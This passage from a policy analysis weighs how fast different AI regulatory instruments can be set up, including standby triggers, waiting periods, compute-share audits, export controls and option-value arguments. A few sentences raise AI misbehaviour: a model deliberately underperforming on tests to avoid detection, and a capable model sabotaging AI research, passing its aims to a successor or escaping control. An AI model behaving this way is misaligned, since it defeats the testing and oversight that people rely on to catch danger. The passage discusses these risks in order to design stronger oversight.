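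Officials also have to understand the reports. Winter and Bullock want governments to hire more experts than current rules require, and suggest a "reserve corps" of industry specialists who would advise in an emergency. Many of the reservists would probably work for the companies under investigation, so governments would still need enough staff of their own to check the advice.

Definitions that an agency can update save time later. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only a new bill could have changed that threshold. A few months after the legislature passed SB 1047, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model whose base model had reportedly cost less than $6 million in its final training run. An earlier version of the bill left more to the regulator, but legislators probably added the cost threshold to reassure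 start-ups that the law would never apply to them.

Winter and Bullock think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation, because even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the money. But legislators' time is scarcer than money. By their count, Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so a bill to prepare for AI has to compete with everything else on the agenda. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and argues that measures which only preserve options are no longer enough.

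### If-then commitments

A standby power goes further than preparation. The legislature grants the authority in advance, and officials may use it only when a stated condition is met. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, described a similar structure in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model gains a specified dangerous capability, its developer must have specified protections in place or delay the model. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to make sure customers couldn't easily get that help from it. People can agree on what should happen if such a model arrives even if they disagree about when it will.

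Standby powers could save a lot of time. A new American licensing regime needs at least 29 months to issue its first licence. With standby powers, Congress would already have passed the law, the agency would have staff and standards, and the ban on unlicensed releases would start when the agency declared that the trigger had been met. If the declaration took a month, the ban would start protecting the public one month into the warning.

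A standby law saves time only if the warning begins after the law is in place. If the warning has already begun, a standby law would be ready no sooner than an ordinary one, though it might pass more easily because it would cost companies little at first. The trigger can also become outdated before it is met, just as a compute threshold does, so the agency needs authority to revise it.

### Who declares the trigger

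The developer usually has the evidence first, but it loses the most by declaring that the trigger has been met. Even so, Anthropic announced in autumn 2026 that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

A developer that helps write the law can also set the trigger for intervention too high. Anthropic's draft federal bill set strict conditions for halting a model. After the draft leaked, safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

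An official can act on secret intelligence and on dangers that nobody listed beforehand, but can also act on weak evidence or for political reasons. Outsiders couldn't judge whether the danger justified the export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026.

An automatic trigger avoids that problem but can fail to activate when an emergency falls just short of its threshold, as the exchanges' market-wide halt did in the flash crash of 2010.

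Any trigger based on tests has to trade missed dangers against false alarms. In a hypothetical example, officials test frontier models every three months. Each test detects a real danger 80 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time, and errors are independent across tests.

| Rule for declaring the trigger | Chance of detecting a real danger in one round | Chance of a false alarm in three safe years |
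|---|---|---|
| One test is positive | 80% | 46% |
| Either of two tests is positive | 96% | 71% |
| Both of two tests are positive | 64% | 3% |

A false alarm that only leads to more frequent reports does little harm, so the sensitive rule would suit the power to require them. Legislators would probably want two positive tests before officials could stop training. If those tests miss a danger in one round, they may catch it three months later. But a model that deliberately does badly on tests could escape detection in every round, so the law should also let officials declare the trigger met on other evidence, such as a serious incident or an employee's report.

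Abuse of emergency powers is harder to prevent than error in using them. Winter and Bullock deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their proposal, although a loss of control or an engineered disease would call for quick executive action. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which they think the government misused powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish a company over a contract negotiation. They note that one might want the government to be able to take similar action in a real emergency.

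Temporary emergency powers can last for decades in the United States. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, as President Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency at the Mexican border. A standby power over AI would be safer if it lapsed after, say, 90 days unless Congress voted to continue it. A court could review the evidence in the meantime. Congress might let a necessary order lapse through inaction, but officials could then declare the trigger again if they had new evidence.

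### The July letter and Amodei's waiting period

Pacing means limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without stopping development. In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Daily Brief reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei and several companies' chief scientists. Critics accused the signatories of seeking rules that would favour their own companies, of being naive about China, and of asking Washington to stop work that they could stop themselves.

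In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. Frontier developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or using it internally. They would submit to mandatory testing and admit embedded evaluators. They would wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. The government could block a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

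The limit on recursive self-improvement is a waiting period. Amodei suggests an initial 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, during which staff may use a new model for safety and security work but not for research on more capable models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between 14 and 60 days to competitive pressure. That pressure is also the best answer to critics who say companies could simply stop by themselves, since a company that waits alone falls behind.

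The effect of a wait depends on when it starts. Suppose again that a dangerous capability is 24 months away at today's pace, at a company whose research pace doubles every six months. Each doubling comes from a new model that the company puts to work on research. The first model is ready after six months' worth of progress at today's pace, and the second after 18 months' worth.

| Waiting period | Arrival if the rule applies from the start | Arrival if the rule applies from month 12 |
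|---|---|---|
| None | Month 13.5 | Month 13.5 |
| 3 months | Month 16.5 | Month 15 |
| 9 months | Month 19.5 | Month 16.5 |

A law that takes 18 months to set up would be in time only if a nine-month waiting period were in force from the start. If the waiting period took 12 months to enact, the law would be late in every case. Because measures that slow development also take time to set up, a voluntary wait or a standby power may be more useful than a stricter statute that arrives a year later.

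Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives estimates from a much more detailed model. If a wait of 60 to 90 days began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if kept up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All the estimates are very uncertain.

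Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei calls this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Both could be right, since a six-week delay may lose a company customers without giving governments much more time.

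### Four options from the AI Futures Project

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes four ways for the US government to slow its own AI companies. It suggests starting with the simplest and moving towards either compute shares or a nine-month delay, which are better but harder to run.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
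| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for example by using all their compute to serve customers | Costly, so suitable only as a stopgap |
| Minimum compute shares | Use, for example, 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety work | Auditors must know what each chip is doing |
| Delay before AI research | Use models for AI research only if they finished training about nine months earlier | Auditors must recognise AI research |
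| Cap on assessed risk | Keep the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe below a limit, for example 1% a month | Nobody can measure the risk reliably |

The example shares leave 5 percent of compute for everything else. To avoid arguments about what counts as safety research, auditors would check that companies published the code and results from the 25 percent of compute set aside for it, with limited exceptions. A company would have little reason to disguise capability research as safety research, because its competitors could read it. The government would also measure how fast capabilities were rising and adjust the shares.

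A second purpose of the nine-month delay is to postpone the opportunity for a sufficiently capable model to sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its own aims.

A cap on assessed risk would reward companies for using safer methods, even less efficient ones. But the example limit of 1 percent a month is far from cautious, since it allows an 11 percent chance of catastrophe over a year and 45 percent over five years. Lifland and colleagues described the cap as probably the ideal system if a government could run it well. By December, Lifland was arguing for limits on research compute instead, and against relying on safety assessments for now.

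### Checking compute shares

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) explain how auditors could check compute shares. A company would first log everything its chips did, recording who started each job, on which chips, for how long and with what data. It would also log which jobs an AI agent had started. Where a customer's contract forbids keeping transcripts, the log would show how much text the model processed but not the text itself.

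The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, and AI and human reviewers would sort the jobs. Anything that helps make models more capable would count as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety. Customers' conversations that the company later used for training would also count as capabilities work. Chips that were broken, in reserve or not yet switched on would go into a separate category.

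Every two weeks or so, the company would publish the totals, an estimate of the error, and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities work. It would choose the projects at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to make these disclosures in financial filings, or under a similar rule, so that executives who lied would face legal penalties.

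The random sample can reveal even a small amount of mislabelled compute, if the descriptions are honest enough for a reader to recognise the projects. If 2 percent of the compute labelled as other work really went to capabilities, a disclosure would include at least one such project 45 percent of the time. Over six disclosures, or about 12 weeks, the chance would rise to 97 percent.

Dean and Larsen admit that the basic method would not withstand companies with a strong incentive to cheat. They worry most about companies running work on somebody else's chips and labeling capabilities research as something else. They think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent with extra measures. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported 20 percent for capabilities research might be using 26 percent, which seems tolerable. But the 70 and 25 percent minimums leave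 5 percent, which the same error could more than double.

In their examples, capabilities research takes 66 percent of compute without pacing and 20 percent with it. If labour and compute matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, this cut reduces research output to 55 percent of its earlier level. A limit set as a fixed share of compute also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. If a company's total compute tripled every year, its research compute would return to its original level after 13 months, although it would still be far below what it would have been without the limit.

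### The delay in chip export controls

American companies would find it easier to slow down if their Chinese competitors slowed down too, and Amodei wants to keep export controls on chips partly for this reason. But these controls act slowly, because they stop new deliveries and leave existing chips running. If a country's computing power would double every year without controls and grow by 25 percent a year with them, the controls would leave it with 11 percent less than it would otherwise have had after three months, 38 percent less after a year and 61 percent less after two. The effect on models comes later still, since developers need months to train and test them.

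Buyers can also stockpile chips before a rule applies, and sellers can design around it. The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers the H800, a chip designed to comply with the rule, until the United States tightened the limits a year later. DeepSeek trained one of its best-known models on H800s.

Controls on chipmaking machines take even longer to work because they affect factories that would have produced chips years later. Limits on renting chips abroad are the exception, since they can cut off computing power that a company is already using. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports three bills on chip controls, including the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported chips. A government that expects to slow its own companies in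 2028 would need to tighten chip sales by about 2026 or 2027 to get much benefit.

### Competition, loopholes and political control

Many opponents of pacing fear that China would overtake the United States. Parekh reports Amodei as saying that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of China. A two-month delay would use up between a sixth and a third of that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. If the lead is closer to three months, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between closed and open-weight models, the delay would use up two-thirds of it.

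Chinese developers might slow down too, because, as Lifland and colleagues point out, they would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. This argument is persuasive for companies that follow the frontier closely, but less so for one that makes its own discoveries. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks the American lead is large enough that Congress and the White House may soon restrict AI development whatever China does. This prediction about politicians doesn't show that the lead would survive a long delay. Lifland thinks a safe slowdown would take many years, longer than any plausible lead, so it would need an international agreement.

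Companies could exploit how these limits are defined. Amodei's wait applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make a series of improvements that are each too small to count as significant. Five successive gains of 9 percent compound to about 54 percent. Lifland and colleagues' nine-month rule avoids this because it depends on a model's age. The rule still requires auditors to separate AI research from ordinary programming, and Dean and Larsen concede that capabilities research is hard to define precisely. They think a rough definition is good enough if companies can't use the remaining categories to make much progress.

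Leicht also thinks companies could fairly easily game limits on inputs such as compute. He would combine these limits with safety standards that a company must meet before continuing, and with direct limits on how much progress it may make in a given time. A company would then have to deceive several kinds of inspector at once. The combination would take longer to set up than any one part, which is a reason to begin with compute shares or a waiting period and add the rest later.

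Critics also disagree about who should control the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. A limit that kept companies in their current positions would benefit the leader. Government control carries the risks that worry Winter and Bullock. Lifland and colleagues accept that a cap on assessed risk would be especially vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government, because the assessments are subjective. Limits based on compute shares or fixed waiting periods leave officials less discretion.

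Leicht argues that people who fear government power won't prevent intervention by refusing to prepare for it. He expects the speed of AI development to alarm politicians sooner or later. If nobody has worked out a better method by then, he thinks they will shut down a laboratory or two, ban new models, or order companies to use all their compute for customers. Lifland and colleagues give the last of these as an example of a temporary pause. Unlike Leicht, they consider it a usable first step, provided that the rules for resuming development are already being written.

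## Choosing instruments when the arrival date is uncertain

No government can prepare every instrument at once, and none knows how much warning it will get. The table below groups the instruments by the warning each one needs, assuming the government decides to act on the day the warning begins. Instruments whose times vary are grouped by the slower figure. Figures marked "Est." are judgements or calculations that depend on judgements. Each of the others comes from at least one real case.

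| Warning needed | Instrument | Set-up time | Time per use | Useful life | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | Existing liability law, as a deterrent | None | 2 to 4 years per lawsuit | Decades | Developers who can pay |
| | Export controls on a named model | Hours | Hours | 1 to 3 months, until other developers match the model | A statute that covers the activity |
| | Standby power | Done before the warning | 1 month (est.) | Years, if officials can revise the trigger (est.) | A legislature that acted early |
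| | Reporting above a compute threshold, by executive order | 3 months | Days (est.) | 15 months (est.) | A statute that allows it |
| | Voluntary testing by an existing institute | 4 months | 1 month | 9 months per test (est.) | Willing companies |
| | Hotline or parallel declarations | 8 days to 10 months | Hours (est.) | Years (est.) | Two willing leaders |
| 1 to 3 years | Reporting above a compute threshold, by statute | 12 to 22 months | Days (est.) | 15 months from the choice of number (est.) | A legislative majority |
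| | Compulsory insurance | 12 months (est.) | Yearly renewal | Decades | Insurers willing to set a price |
| | Waiting period before a model works on AI research | 12 months (est.) | 2 to 3 months (est.) | Years (est.) | Auditors who can recognise AI research |
| | Compulsory testing by a new institute | 1 to 2 years (est.) | 1 month (est.) | 9 months per test (est.) | Expert staff and a statute |
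| 3 to 10 years | Licensing | 2½ to 5 years to the first licence (est.) | 6 to 12 months | Decades for the agency, one model per licence (est.) | Safety standards |
| | Treaty between a few powers, with inspections | 22 to 59 months | Days (est.) | 15 years | Agreed definitions and known data centres |
| | Limits that rely on chip meters | 5½ to 8 years (est.) | Continuous | Until dangerous training needs very few chips (est.) | Control of the chip factories |
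| Over 10 years | Worldwide treaty with inspection of undeclared sites | 17 years | Days (est.) | Decades | Consent of nearly every government |

Many of the measured figures rest on one or two cases. The range of 12 to 22 months for a reporting statute comes from California and New York. The EU took 45 months to apply its first AI rules, and using that figure would move the reporting statute row down a group.

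Most instruments in the first group rely on existing statutes, institutes or case law, so a country without those can use little from that group besides diplomacy.

With a long warning, the quick instruments are still useful but need frequent renewal. If tests stay useful for nine months and a threshold for 15, a government would need about 13 generations of tests and eight revisions of the threshold over ten years. Liability and insurance last much longer without new legislation.

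### Weighing speed against strength

Suppose instrument A would remove 50 percent of a risk but needs four years to set up, while instrument B would remove only 20 percent but needs six months. Suppose also that there is a 40 percent chance that the danger is more than four years away, and a 90 percent chance that it is more than six months away. Multiplying each instrument's effect by the chance that it is ready in time gives A a score of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and B a score of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

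A is slightly better on these figures. If the chance that the danger takes more than four years to arrive falls to 30 percent, A's score falls to 0.15 and B is better. The two are equal at 36 percent. Forecasts differ too much for anyone to say with confidence whether the true chance is above or below 36 percent.

A government can often build both instruments, and then the order in which it builds them matters more than the choice between them. Suppose B also removes 20 percent of the risk A leaves, so that together they remove 60 percent. Suppose too that there is a 38 percent chance that the danger arrives after four and a half years.

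| Plan | Expected share of the risk removed |
|---|---|
| B only | 0.18 |
| A only | 0.20 |
| A first, then B | 0.24 |
| B first, then A | 0.33 |
| Both at the same time | 0.34 |

Building B first protects people during the four years when A doesn't exist. It also delays A by six months, but that does little harm here. A government with one drafting team would get almost as much protection as one with two.

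Passing B first could make A less likely, because a weak law can relieve the pressure for a stronger one. Congress, for example, passed an ineffective steamboat act in 1838 and took 14 years to replace it. But even if passing B halved the chance that A ever came into force, B followed by A would still score about 0.26, compared with 0.20 for A alone.

B's useful life is a bigger problem. The score of 0.18 assumes that B works whenever the danger arrives. If *e* is the share of the risk an instrument removes, *T* is the date the danger arrives, and *S* and *L* are the set-up time and useful life, the score is

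*e* × [P(*T* > *S*) − P(*T* > *S* + *L*)].

If B lasts only 15 months, and there is a 70 percent chance that the danger arrives after month 21, B scores 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.04. A quick instrument with a short life is therefore a poor choice unless the government pays people to keep it up to date.

### The case for waiting

Some writers think governments should often hold off on new AI laws. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A company that owns land next to its factory can wait and expand there only if demand turns out to be high. That option is worth money, and the company gives it up when it builds. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option because they can act later with better information. On this view, a new rule is justified only if the net benefit of adopting it now exceeds the value of the option given up.

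He points out that AI is still subject to rules while lawmakers wait. By his count, more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents already relate to it, and agencies can use their existing powers over consumer protection and product recalls. He accepts that waiting leaves companies unsure what the law will require, which is one reason some of them lobby for federal legislation. For existential risks, he thinks "detection is more important than prevention".

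Dickinson and Frazier (2025) add in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that bad statutes are hard to remove because businesses reorganise around them. For example, a California furniture flammability rule became a national standard in practice, and potentially toxic flame retardants spread with it. Dickinson and Frazier also predicted that compute thresholds would soon cover far more models than legislators intended. California's threshold instead missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. This supports their suspicion of detailed early rules, but it is a weak reason to have no rule.

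If legislators must act, Dickinson and Frazier would have each law expire unless the legislature renews it (a sunset clause) and take effect only when the agency can enforce it (a sunrise clause). A sunset clause makes a mistake easier to correct, but a sunrise clause could add years to set-up time unless the legislature also pays for the staff.

The comparison with finance has limits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how businesses adopt AI, cites earlier work under which a real option requires a credible right to act later, a bounded downside and a meaningful decision still to make. A regulator that can act within weeks has a credible right to act later, but a legislature that needs two and a half years to create a licensing agency doesn't if the warning lasts 14 months. The downside of waiting is bounded when the risk is a chatbot giving poor tax advice, but hardly when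 it is an engineered disease.

Rinehart's preference for detection is easier to defend, but it favours passing some laws early, such as reporting duties.

### Irreversible harm

Environmental economists used the same reasoning in the 1970s to argue for restraint. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, considered decisions such as whether to build on a tract of wild land. An owner who preserves the land this year can still build next year, but one who builds can't restore it. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version, in which the owner learns the true future benefits at the start of the second period. If *D* is the future benefit of having developed the land and *P* the future benefit of having preserved it, the option value of preserving it now is

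E[max(*D*, *P*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*P*]),

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. The first term is what the owner can expect from learning first and then choosing. The second is what the owner can expect from choosing now, on the averages. The difference is never negative, because an owner who learns more can always ignore the information.

The release of an open-weight model is irreversible in the same way. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release has a 60 percent chance of bringing society a lasting gain of 100 and a 40 percent chance of a lasting loss of 120. The average is a gain of 12, so a government that looked only at averages would allow it. If a year of testing would reveal which case is true, the government could allow the release only in the good case and expect a gain of 0.6 × 100 = 60. The option value is the difference, 48, and the delay is worthwhile unless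 society loses more than that from a year without the model.

Fisher also proves that this option value is formally the same as the one in the theory of business investment, which Rinehart applies to regulation. Option value therefore adds to the case for whichever choice people can more easily reverse, provided that they will learn something in the meantime. It doesn't by itself favour waiting to regulate over waiting to release.

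Both choices are usually somewhat hard to reverse. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, compares the two effects in one model. A policy costs an unrecoverable $2 billion and prevents 300,000 tons of pollutant emissions a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year. In ten years people will learn whether the figure is $10 or $30 from then on, with equal chances. Adopting the policy at once has a net benefit of $500 million, so an ordinary cost–benefit analysis would recommend it.

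If 2 percent of the pollutant disappears each year, waiting ten years and then adopting the policy only if the damage is high is better than adopting at once by $87 million. If only 1 percent disappears, the damage is harder to reverse, and adopting at once is better by $162 million. Making the policy easier to reverse also favors adopting at once. On Pindyck's original figures, adopting at once is better if repealing the policy in year ten would recover more than about three-quarters of its cost, which is an argument for sunset clauses.

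Greater uncertainty favours waiting in this model because the government can still adopt the policy if the news is bad, so only the money it might save matters for the decision. If the damage in ten years will be either $0 or $40 per ton, the advantage of waiting grows to $506 million.

That assumption fits a pollutant that builds up slowly, and it would fit a slow rise in AI fraud, but not a model that escapes control in year three, because the government would no longer have the choice it was keeping open. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) draws the same distinction in climate policy. Waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but early action becomes more valuable when learning is slow and the system could soon pass a tipping point.

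Restraint also limits what people can learn about a technology by using it, a drawback that Fisher's model leaves out. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models learning both by doing and by waiting, and recommends a limit on the speed of development that adjusts as evidence comes in. It describes the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments as premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. The paper made this assessment in June 2026, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face became public. The break-in did limited damage, so the assessment may still be right about 2023, but three years without a disaster are weak evidence about what will happen in the next three.

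Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) also finds that society should adopt a risky new technology gradually while learning about it. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster progress makes slower adoption optimal. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a pause can be worth more later than now. If that holds in practice, it would be a reason to keep the power to pause in reserve.

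### Friedman's variance condition

In 1953 Friedman gave a mathematical condition for when economic policy does more good than harm. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, derive it. Let *X* be how far national income would depart from its normal level without the policy, and *Y* the amount the policy adds or subtracts. Income then departs from normal by *X* + *Y*, and the variance of that sum, a measure of how much it fluctuates, is

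σ_X² + σ_Y² + 2ρσ_Xσ_Y,

where σ_X and σ_Y are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the two and ρ is the correlation between them. The policy makes the economy steadier only if this is less than σ_X², which requires

ρ < −σ_Y/(2σ_X).

A policy that is right slightly more often than it is wrong can therefore make things worse. To reduce the original fluctuations, ρ must be below −0.5 if the policy's effects are as large as those fluctuations, and below −0.25 if they are half as large.

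Delay weakens the negative correlation between a policy's effects and the income swings they are meant to offset. Suppose income rises and falls in a regular six-year cycle, and a policy of equal size pushes the other way but arrives late. It steadies the economy only if it is less than 12 months late, a sixth of the cycle. A policy half as strong can be about 15 months late and still help, so officials who know they will be slow should do less.

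*Why Did Milton Friedman Win the Nobel Prize?* calls this analysis his most important contribution to the subject. Chatelain and Ralf think much less of it, because Friedman discussed lags but left them out of his equation. The equation treats each period separately, as if today's policy had no effect on tomorrow's problem. The economist A. W. Phillips had warned in 1954 that a policy that looks satisfactory in such a static model can destabilise an economy that changes over time.

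Only part of this applies to AI regulation, namely that a strong rule has to match the danger closely, both in when it applies and in which models it covers. Britain's red flag rule stopped matching the danger once light petrol cars appeared.

But variance is the wrong measure for most AI risks, because it penalizes unusually safe years as much as unusually dangerous ones. A stimulus that arrives during a boom makes the boom worse, whereas a month of unnecessary model testing wastes time and money without creating a comparable danger. Also, nobody can estimate ρ for a catastrophe that has never happened. The condition is more useful for recurring harms, such as fraud, where a regulator can repeatedly tighten and relax its rules and see whether the changes were well timed.

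### Planning for early or late arrival

People who work on AI safety have a related disagreement about whether to prepare mainly for AI that arrives soon or for AI that arrives later. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) defined "soon" as within 20 years and "later" as the 50 years after that, and argued that early arrival deserved more attention than its probability suggested. If AI comes later, many more people will have worked on the problem by then, so one extra person now makes less difference.

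His first model assumes that the chance of solving a problem rises with the logarithm of the total work on it, so an extra unit of work is worth 1/*x* when the total is *x*. He compared the value of work on early arrival with that of work on late arrival by multiplying three ratios, using median estimates from a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They estimated that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that work aimed at it was 1.5 times as relevant because people can foresee its conditions better, and that the later problem would receive ten times as much total work. The product is 3.3, so work on early arrival was about three times as valuable.

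The second model assumes that work done now attracts more people later, and that this growth continues until AI arrives. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has already received, and the median estimate from Cotton-Barratt's colleagues was that the later problem had received three times as much. The value of work on early arrival relative to late arrival is therefore 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on late arrival about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the models, and recommended a portfolio of separate efforts.

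The probabilities have likely shifted since 2015. His "soon" runs to 2035, and several recent forecasts for highly capable AI fall well before that. If early and late arrival are now equally likely and nothing else has changed, work on early arrival is 15 times as valuable in the first model and three times in the second. But far more people now work on AI safety, many with early arrival in mind, so the ratio of ten is probably too high. A later model in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* also suggests that funders should probably be spending more now.

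Another argument for planning around an early date is that the plan is easier to change. If the danger doesn't come by then, people can turn to longer projects, but if it comes sooner than they expected, they can't recover the lost years. The arguments for planning around a later date are that junior staff will have more influence in ten years, a future government may be more willing to regulate, and people don't want to spend a career preparing for something that never happens. Cotton-Barratt suspected that fear of looking foolish already kept people away from early scenarios. He also saw a risk that failed predictions of early arrival would make it harder to get attention for the later danger.

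Work on instruments whose steps have to follow one another can't wait just because the danger is expected late, since adding people later won't make up the lost time. A treaty, for example, can't enter into force before its members ratify it, however many lawyers work on it. Suppose a government is confident that the danger won't arrive until January 2032. A licensing regime on the slower schedule takes 61 months, so Congress would have to start on it in December 2026. Research for a late arrival can reasonably wait if more people could do it faster later on.
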